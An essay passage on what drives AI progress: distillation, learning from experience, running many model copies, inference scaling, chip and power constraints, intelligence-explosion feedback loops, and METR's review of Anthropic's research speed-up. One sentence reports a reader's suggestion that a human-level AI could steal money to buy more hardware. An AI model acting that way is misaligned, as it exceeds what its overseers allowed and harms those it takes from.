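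3. Experience doesn't run out, and it becomes more useful as the system improves, because a better system can try harder things.
4. So most of what AI systems learn will eventually come from experience.

The main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

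Developers have already moved some way in this direction. American AI companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

The main objection is that AlphaZero and AlphaProof had a perfect way to tell whether they had succeeded and could practice as fast as their computers allowed, while most real-world tasks have neither advantage. Silver and Sutton reply that the world has many measurable results that could serve as rewards, such as exam scores, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels. People could help choose which results to reward and change them if the system pursues the wrong thing. A system could also learn to predict the effects of its actions and practice on those predictions.

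This reply is convincing for tasks with frequent measurements. A health assistant could learn within days whether its advice helps people sleep. It is weaker when the result that matters comes late, because a treatment that improves this month's blood test may not help patients live longer. More copies of the system could run more trials at once, but they would not shorten a five-year trial. Practicing on predictions helps only as far as the predictions are accurate, and in a new field the system has little experience to base them on.

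Much therefore depends on whether skills learned on quick, checkable tasks carry over to slow, unclear ones. If a model that practices mathematics and programming also gets better at planning experiments in biology, it may need only a few real trials to make progress there. If its skills carry over poorly, knowledge could grow very quickly in some fields while growth in others stays limited by the speed of experiments. The agents that did well at engineering but badly at open-ended research in 2026 are some evidence that skills carry over poorly, although both skills could still improve.

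### Learning from another model

A model can learn through distillation, at lower cost, what another model learned through expensive practice. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) defines distillation as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, a method called distillation. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, Hindustan Times reports. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. About 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of distillation, a tiny amount compared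 with pretraining. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more on a few narrow ones.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes an estimate by the think tank IFP of how much such distillation helps. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the average gap of seven months in Epoch AI's data, though that gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

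These estimates are rough, because the 13-month figure depends on how ability has risen with compute in the past, and there is little direct evidence on distillation at this scale. Chinese companies also save money by following in other ways, such as buying training tasks months later at a lower price. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data others collect from its models by 90 to 99 percent. This may provide a better test, because the gap should widen if the safeguards hold and distillation is worth half a year.

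Distillation lets a follower catch up again after every release, but it doesn't obviously help anyone get ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, one reason was that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the leader.

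But a student model can sometimes surpass its teacher. Mandal and colleagues point to several experiments in which a model trained on the probabilities its predecessor gave to every possible answer outperformed that predecessor. These probabilities contain more information than the correct answer alone, such as which wrong answers are nearly right. A company can also let a model think for a long time and then train it to give the same answers quickly. AlphaZero does this with its search, and the process can repeat for as long as extra thinking finds better answers.

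### Copies that pool what they learn

Copies of an AI system can share experience in a way that people can't. A surgeon, for example, can't give a student the skill gained from a thousand operations. Because copies of a model start with identical parameters, each can practice on different tasks, and the training program can average the resulting adjustments and apply them to every copy. Developers already train models on thousands of chips in this way. In principle, a thousand copies that each worked for a year could produce one model with a thousand years of experience.

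Copies that have already diverged are harder to combine, but it can be done. Kim and colleagues distilled eight separately trained models into a single model the size of one of them, and it kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging the eight models' predictions. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined their abilities in a single model.

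A thousand copies of an AI working for a day learn less than one copy would in a thousand days, because later lessons build on earlier ones. If the copies don't share what they learn until night, they may all make the same mistake during the day. Averaging what more copies learn makes each adjustment to the AI more accurate, but past some point it hardly reduces the number of adjustments needed.

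Most models in use today learn nothing from their work until the developer trains a new version. If its customers allowed it, a company could train that version on records of millions of conversations and tasks. It would still need to tell which attempts had succeeded, and many users never report whether the advice they got worked.

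## What more hardware gives a finished system

A finished model's parameters stay fixed, but its owner can still run it on more chips. Suppose a company keeps its software exactly as it is and gets ten times as many chips overnight. It could use them to:

- train a larger model with the same methods;
- run more copies of the model it has;
- make each copy think faster;
- let each copy think for longer about each problem.

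The larger model takes longest because the company has to train it first. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AI systems the world could run, puts the training runs for GPT-3 and GPT-4 at 35 and 95 days. Under the scaling law, ten times the compute would remove about a third of the reducible loss. The new model would also have about three times as many parameters, so generating each token would take about three times as much compute. The other three uses could begin immediately, but they compete for the same chips.

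### The hardware overhang argument

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which people can divert large amounts of computing hardware to powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) built an argument on this idea in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They started from a common forecast that cheap processors as powerful as a human brain would soon lead to human-level AI, and asked what would happen if the software took much longer to develop than the hardware.

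Sandberg summarized their answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first human-level system will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They will have little left to run extra copies, so any intelligence explosion can go only as fast as the supply of hardware grows.

If software is the last requirement for human-level AI, hardware will have kept improving while the software was being developed. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and the software arrives 20 years after the hardware for one human-level system became affordable. The same money then buys enough hardware for 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, such systems. The owner could run 1,000 copies on the first day, or try to run fewer systems that are faster or larger.

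Oddly, this means that people who are optimistic about software should expect human-level AI to come early and improve gradually, while pessimists should expect it to come late and improve suddenly. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but gradual change.

He and Shulman saw some evidence that software was the obstacle. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. Salamon (2011) wrote that most AI researchers of the time also suspected software was the obstacle, and concluded that the first human-level systems might be able to run much faster than humans. Bostrom later cited the overhang as one reason to expect low recalcitrance.

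Katja Grace made the same objection to this as to Bostrom's argument about reading. She argued that if hardware is cheap and can partly make up for poor software, developers should already be using a lot of it before their systems reach human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* adds that nobody would develop a promising system on primitive machines for years and scale it up only at the last moment. One reader of Grace's guide suggested that a human-level system could earn or steal the money for more hardware, but thought this would matter only for a very small project.

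The history of language models supports the objection. Developers found software that improved with scale, then increased the training compute of their largest models about fivefold a year. This is much closer to Sandberg's gradual case than to one in which the program arrives 20 years late.

Some people once saw the overhang as a reason to develop AI as quickly as possible, because if the best systems always needed most of the world's hardware, no breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of fast copies. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls this plan suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to align such systems.

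### From one training run to a million copies

There is a good reply to Grace's objection, at least for systems that need far more computing power to train than to run. Even if developers use every chip they can afford, they use many of them for training, and those chips can run the model when training ends.

Training takes about 6*ND* operations, and generating a token takes about 2*N*. In the time it took to train a model, the same computers could therefore generate

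$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

tokens, or three times as many as the model trained on. The number of parameters cancels out, because a larger model costs more to train and more to run.

Suppose a model with 10¹² active parameters trains on 3 × 10¹³ tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The run takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If it lasts 100 days, the same computers could generate 9 × 10¹³ tokens in the next 100 days, or about ten million a second. That is enough to run a million copies of the model at ten tokens a second each. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. If the difference is a factor of ten, the computers can run 100,000 copies.

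Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts at about 380 words a minute, or about eight tokens a second. But a model may need more tokens than a person for the same work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for each METR software task that takes a person an hour. A copy running nonstop at ten tokens a second generates 864,000 tokens a day, enough for about one to nine hours of human work.

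The 100,000 copies would therefore replace between about 11,000 and 110,000 people working eight hours a day, on tasks the model can do. Even the low figure is about as large as the staff of the leading AI companies in 2025, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's whole supply of inference chips in 2025 could run 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million.

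Other estimates vary just as widely. Tom Davidson calculated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates several hundred million copies running for a year each, based on a forecast in which training a human-level system takes far more compute than running it. By the 3*D* formula, running 300 million copies at ten tokens a second for a year would require about 3 × 10¹⁶ training tokens, almost a thousand times as many as DeepSeek used. So the highest estimates don't fit models trained mainly on human text.

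The formula also suggests that the number of copies will no longer grow automatically if text runs out. If developers make models larger but train them on the same text, each training cluster can run the same number of copies as before, though each copy is more capable. RL raises the number because practice adds to the compute a company needs for training without increasing the compute needed to run the finished model.

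But the company also needs chips to serve its customers, and it may want to start training its next model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. A company that wanted a million AI researchers would have to turn customers away or delay the next model. The overhang therefore consists mostly of busy chips that a company could reassign. It would probably reassign them if AI researchers became valuable enough, and this would be much faster than building a data center.

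### Why copies are cheaper than speed

To generate a token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. They can process thousands of prompt tokens for each read of the parameters. But when the model writes, each token depends on the previous one, so the chips have to read the parameters again for each new token. With only one copy of the model running, most of the arithmetic units sit idle while the parameters are read from memory.

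Companies get around this by running many copies together. The copies here are separate sequences of text that share one set of parameters, so the chips can read the parameters once and then produce the next token for every copy.

Epoch AI modeled this process for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, and adjusted the model to fit 111 real test runs of its predecessor. For a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, its figures imply roughly the following:

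| Copies on one rack | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 124 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 104 | 104,000 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 356,000 |

These calculations leave out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. It would raise the speeds, but the trade-off between the number of copies and the speed of each would remain. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 slows each one by less than a fifth. Reducing it from 10,000 to 100 makes each copy only about three and a half times as fast and cuts total output by 97 percent. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) derives a similar trade-off between speed and cost for several popular models.

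So a company can't simply exchange a million copies at human speed for 1,000 copies at a thousand times human speed. Speeds have risen slowly. *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*, a 2023 essay, reported that GPT-4 typically produced 20 tokens a second or less. In 2026, Epoch AI's spot checks found 30 to 35 for GPT-5.5 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dario Amodei has explained that better chips make models faster, that larger models run slower, and that the two effects had roughly canceled out.

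In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects a training cluster to run millions of copies of a model, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will run a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6 percent of its compute by the end of 2027. That forecast assumes specialized chips and much more efficient software, so it doesn't describe what a finished model would gain from more of today's hardware.

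Long tasks reduce the number of copies that can run at once. Each copy keeps a record of the text it has already processed, and the chips must reread that record for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, the record takes up about 280 megabytes after 8,000 tokens and 16 times as much after 128,000. Epoch AI estimates that all of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

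If that 40-fold drop applied to the worked example, the 100,000 copies would shrink to 2,500. That figure is probably too low, because Epoch AI assumed that the chips process every prompt from the beginning, while an agent in a long session can reuse most of the earlier processing. But research agents need long records, so the chips can probably run far fewer copies doing research than answering short questions.

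### Why copies don't add up to a smarter system

Sandberg's summary treats the "effective intelligence" of an AI system as proportional to its hardware, whether the hardware makes it faster, larger or more numerous. For copies, this is true only if the work divides perfectly. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a project can be shared among *n* copies and the rest has to happen in order. Then the project goes faster by a factor of

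$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

If 90 percent of the work can be shared, ten copies finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and 1,000 copies finish 9.9 times as fast. Even a million copies can't finish 10 times as fast, because the remaining tenth of the work takes the same time regardless of the number of copies.

Sandberg applied this reasoning to people. He thought that 10,000 researchers working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 working on the same problem for ten, because each step needs the results of the one before. He offered this as a reason for slow progress in AI before the first human-level system, but the same limit applies to copies of that system.

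Faster thinking helps with the steps that copies can't divide among themselves. A copy that thinks ten times as fast finishes each step that is purely thinking in a tenth of the time. This is why Davidson and Houlden assumed that research gains more from AI systems that think 30 times as fast than from 30 times as many. But faster thinking doesn't shorten waits. Amodei notes that slow responses from the physical world or other software may hold fast systems back, and AI researchers would also have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

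Copies of one model also duplicate each other's work, probably more than different people would, because they have the same knowledge and blind spots. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems on its first try. If each attempt at a problem is an independent coin flip, ten copies will solve about 99.9 percent of the problems between them. If the model always solves the same half, ten copies will solve only 50 percent. Real models are somewhere in between, and someone also has to recognize which of the ten answers is right.

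Copies of an AI system could coordinate more easily than people. *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* describes a system that splits into ten copies to investigate ten lines of thought. A model can read what all ten have written very quickly because it processes a whole prompt in parallel, while a manager with ten assistants has to read their reports one by one. This makes copies especially useful for searches with many independent options and a quick test for each, though they are less useful for a problem that nobody knows how to divide.

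### Longer thinking on each problem

Inference scaling means using extra hardware for longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord tried to work out how much of the progress from reasoning models came from longer reasoning and how much from better training.

He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with an earlier version of Sonnet that he assumed it was built from. On three benchmarks, he drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different lengths of reasoning. He then read off what it would score if it wrote no more than the older model. Any advantage left at that length must come from training, and he attributed the rest of the gain to longer thinking:

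| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock olympiad qualifier (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The gains were log-linear, like those from RL steps in Microsoft AI's model. On the first benchmark, the 28-point gain took about 30 times as many tokens, or roughly 19 points for each tenfold increase. A company with ten times the hardware could gain about 19 points, and another 19 would take a hundred times the original hardware.

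Ord's percentages come from one pair of models, and they don't separate causes as cleanly as the table suggests. The older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, because models learn to reason productively at that length through RL. The figures do show how much of the improvement a company has to pay for again every time somebody uses the model.

In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord (2025) concluded from results like these that more of AI's future progress will have to come from longer thinking, and that this makes rapid progress less likely.

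In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord then used METR's chart of the length of task each model could complete at different levels of spending. He divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate to compare with about $120 for a human software engineer.

The models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their most economical, but far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

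That warning doesn't affect comparisons within one model. GPT-5's rates come to about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. If costs keep rising at that pace, ten times the spending doubles the length of task a model can complete. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every five months, so using ten times the hardware for longer thinking would extend it about as much as five months of ordinary progress.

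Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He took this as moderate evidence that METR's trend depends partly on spending that can't keep growing. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes this reading, because a person also costs eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, without being less efficient. It counts a rise in cost as inference scaling only if the cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task.

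Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, expects a model's costs to rise in step with human costs up to a certain length of task, after which extra thinking helps less and less. A better model keeps the costs in step for longer tasks. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. Exceptions include the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the models probably did far more thinking relative to the human cost.

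Ord and Redwood Research agree that returns fall once a model nears its limit. Redwood Research guesses that on tasks with easily checked answers, eight times the compute might double the length of task a model can complete, which is close to the rate in GPT-5's costs. The two disagree about how much recent models have relied on that expensive range. Ord's evidence is a weak correlation among a few models, and Redwood Research illustrated its argument with made-up data. A reader of the Redwood Research post proposed testing this by checking whether the cost of METR's tasks is doubling faster than their length.

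High costs also tend to fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A company that spends ten times as much on a system's thinking may therefore get an ability only months before it becomes affordable. That lead matters little to most customers, but a company could use it to do AI research.

Besides making abilities available sooner, longer thinking could help train better models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a possible form of recursive self-improvement in which companies train each new model to quickly give the answers its predecessor needed a long time to find. AlphaZero used its search in a similar way during training.

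## How fast the hardware can grow

A company can switch its existing chips to AI research almost immediately, but only once. Any further gain from hardware has to come from new chips, which require factories, electricity and a lot of money.

### More chips and better chips

The first four growth rates below are from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI calculated the last two from the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

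| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Capital spending of the five companies | 1.7× |
| Cash from the five companies' operations | 1.23× |

If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and the amount a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year, which matches the growth in the five companies' investment. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 56 percent of the growth in computing power and better chips for 44 percent. Chips improve in spurts. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

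Epoch AI attributes about 40 percent of the growth in compute for individual training runs to using more chips and a third to longer runs, which leaves roughly a quarter for better chips. Runs can't keep getting longer, because at some point a developer would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027.

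The largest training runs have therefore grown faster than the supply of chips, and the leading companies have also been taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20 percent share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. The share they don't yet use is an overhang, which lets them grow faster than the world's supply only until they are using all of it.

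### Factories, memory and power

An AI chip needs three scarce components: a processor, high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data, and advanced packaging, which joins the two on a thin layer of silicon. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processors. In principle they could make many more processors by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but the extra processors would be useless without more memory and packaging.

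When one shortage in AI chip production eases, another part becomes the limit. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. After the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging lines, memory became the main limit, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new memory production lines. Advanced processors may be the next limit.

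Even with enough factories, a finished chip ships about 16 weeks after its processor leaves the production line. A data center to run the chips takes around two years to build if it draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, but new transmission lines typically take about ten. New American power plants have recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid.

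These delays make the near future fairly predictable. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the largest site in January 2028 would have the power of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip from 2022. The largest site planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have the power of 3.7 million. A company that decided today to build something bigger would probably not finish it by then.

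### The forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. That would mean a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030, about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030, in operations |
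|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which was trained on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as many operations. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

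The last limit exists because a model has to process batches of training data one after another. Each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the network's layers and between chips, and adding chips doesn't shorten that time.

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was likely to be feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. So far the forecast looks good, and in some respects cautious:

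- **Training runs.** Fourfold growth ending at 2 × 10²⁹ in 2030 implies a largest run of about 8 × 10²⁶ in 2026. *Trends in AI* lists no newer run, but Epoch AI puts Grok 4, from 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, an outsider's estimate, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷.
- **Packaging.** TSMC's plans in 2024 implied that it could package about 55,000 wafers (discs of silicon that hold many chips) a month by the end of 2025. It reached 65,000 to 75,000.
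- **Power.** The forecast expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana already has about 1.1.

The main difference is that chip components have been scarcer than power, although power could become the tighter limit before 2030. The training-run comparison is also weak evidence, because the leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they use.

### Who pays for it

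The 2024 forecast addressed what would be technically possible, but not whether anyone would pay for it. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies' investment rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying near that level until 2030.

The companies' investment is growing much faster than their cash from operations, so they increasingly need outside money. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

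The forecast of flat spending after 2027 may well be wrong. Between January and July 2026, analysts raised their forecast for 2026 AI investment from about $485 billion to $730 billion. Sales of AI services could also pay for more chips, which would create a feedback loop. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year.

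But once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, total spending will have to grow about 2.7 times a year (4/1.49) for their compute to keep growing fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029, or 6 to 7 percent of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

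### Three feedback loops

AI could also help to make the hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three loops:

- In the software loop, AI systems write better AI software.
- In the chip technology loop, they do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. The same factories then produce better chips.
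- In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots do all the physical work too, from mining the materials to running the factories, and so make more chips.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the new chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
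| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ times, or 10¹⁴ using all of the sun's energy |

The percentages assume that AI has already automated all the work in that loop and that regulation or conflict doesn't get in the way. As with software, a loop accelerates if its returns are above 1.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of research on chip technology has historically produced about five doublings of performance per dollar. Thorstad, arguing against Bostrom, cites an 18-fold rise in chip research between 1971 and 2014, which implies almost the same ratio. An 18-fold rise is 4.2 doublings. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times over that period, or five times for each doubling of research. Ideas became much harder to find, but the returns were still far higher than most estimates for software. But part of the gain came from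 better laboratories and equipment, so the returns to thinking alone must be lower.

The argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chip factories, doubling the number of robots doubles how much they can build. That gives returns of exactly 1, and any improvement in the robots raises returns above 1. Scarce materials could lower the returns, though new technology has usually more than made up for shortages. The argument is convincing only once robots can do all the work, because any step that still needed people would limit the rest.

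### Why the slower loops could reach further

If chip production uses only energy captured on Earth, the software loop has the most room to grow of the three in these estimates, but the slower loops would add to its gains. Software and chip technology together could raise effective compute by a factor of 10¹⁸. Adding chip production could raise that to 10²³, or to 10³² if it used all of the sun's energy. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for the first two loops together and 90 percent for all three. New hardware could also restart stalled software progress by allowing larger experiments and methods that work only at large scale.

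The software ceiling is also the least certain, because it depends on a comparison with human learning like Davidson and Houlden's. The hardware limits are based more on physics. Davidson and colleagues expect a hundredfold improvement from current chip technology and a millionfold improvement from approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information in an ordinary computer.

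Reaching these limits would take a long time at recent rates. The energy efficiency of AI chips improved by about 28 percent a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, a hundredfold gain would take 19 years and a millionfold gain would take 56. Even if chip production doubled every year, a 10⁵-fold increase would take about 17 years. An explosion in hardware therefore depends on AI making the delays much shorter.

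Davidson and colleagues think very fast hardware growth is possible in principle. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and each new fly has a brain, so physics allows some kinds of computing machinery to multiply that quickly. However, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and general-purpose chips may take longer to make. Nobody knows how to build a chip factory that can multiply as quickly as flies do.

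They consider several sequences plausible. In one, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and progress speeds up again only much later, when automated research and factories produce more and better chips. In another, software improves enough for AI to redesign the factories, so the hardware loops start quickly. They think Bostrom's fast case, a rise to superintelligence within minutes or days, is now very unlikely, because compute is limited and training a new model takes about three months.

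### AI in chip design

AI already does some of the work of designing chips. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a reinforcement learning system that decides where to place the large blocks of a chip. The system finished in less than six hours a job that could take engineers months, and Google has used it on several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found that older methods and commercial software often did as well or better. Google replied that the San Diego researchers hadn't first trained the system on earlier chips, as Google's engineers do.

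AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the ones that score best in automatic tests. It found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also made one of the main calculations in training Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut their training time by 1 percent, and simplified a circuit for a future TPU.

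These savings are worth a lot of money to Google but add little to the growth of computing power. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so it grew by 0.7 percent every two or three days. Newer AI systems may contribute more. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. But the gap could come from better memory and human engineering as well as from AI.

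Chip design is also the quickest part of the chip technology loop, since factories can start printing a new design within weeks. Improving ASML's machines takes longer because ASML has to build the new machines and install them in factories. AI has mostly helped where it can test ideas on a computer. Research that needs physical experiments, or depends on skills that engineers pass on in person, is harder to automate.

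### If hardware spending slows

Slower hardware growth could also slow software progress. Researchers made past software gains while their compute was growing several-fold a year. That growth let them run more experiments and find methods that help only at larger scale.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. Suppose a company's compute grows fourfold a year and its research staff 2.5-fold, and compute has a weight of two-thirds in research, as Ho and Whitfill calculated. Total research effort then grows by

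$$4^{2/3} \times 2.5^{1/3} \approx 3.4$$

times a year. If spending levels off and compute grows only as fast as chips improve, the 4 becomes 1.49 and research effort grows about 1.8-fold. With constant returns to research, software progress would eventually fall to a little under half its former rate. If the weight of compute is only one-third, it would fall to about 70 percent.

The full effect would take years to appear. If spending levelled off after 2027, the world's stock of AI compute would still nearly double in 2028 and grow about 1.7-fold in 2029, because each year's purchases add to the chips already running. Companies would also have more reason to look for efficient methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a recent pause in the growth of pretraining partly to a shortage of chips and partly to cheaper ways of improving models. AI kept improving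 during the pause, but OpenAI's total compute also roughly quadrupled in 2025, so the improvement doesn't show that software can advance without more hardware.

The calculation also assumes that people do the research. If AI systems did it instead, better software would increase the number of researchers even with flat spending, and the outcome would depend on how well those researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments. A spending slowdown that came before AI systems could do most of the research would therefore probably delay an explosion more than a later slowdown would.

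## Which source drove the measured speed-up

All three of Bostrom's sources have contributed to AI progress, but a source can explain a speedup only if it adds more progress per year than it used to. For example, training compute could grow fivefold every year and account for most of the progress without making that progress any faster from one year to the next.

In November and December 2026, the public got its first detailed look at the pace of progress inside two leading companies. Anthropic's benchmark scores had begun to rise about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall about seven times as fast. These measures reflect different parts of a model's development, so the changes may have different causes.

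### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

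The results are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgment about what caused the speedup.

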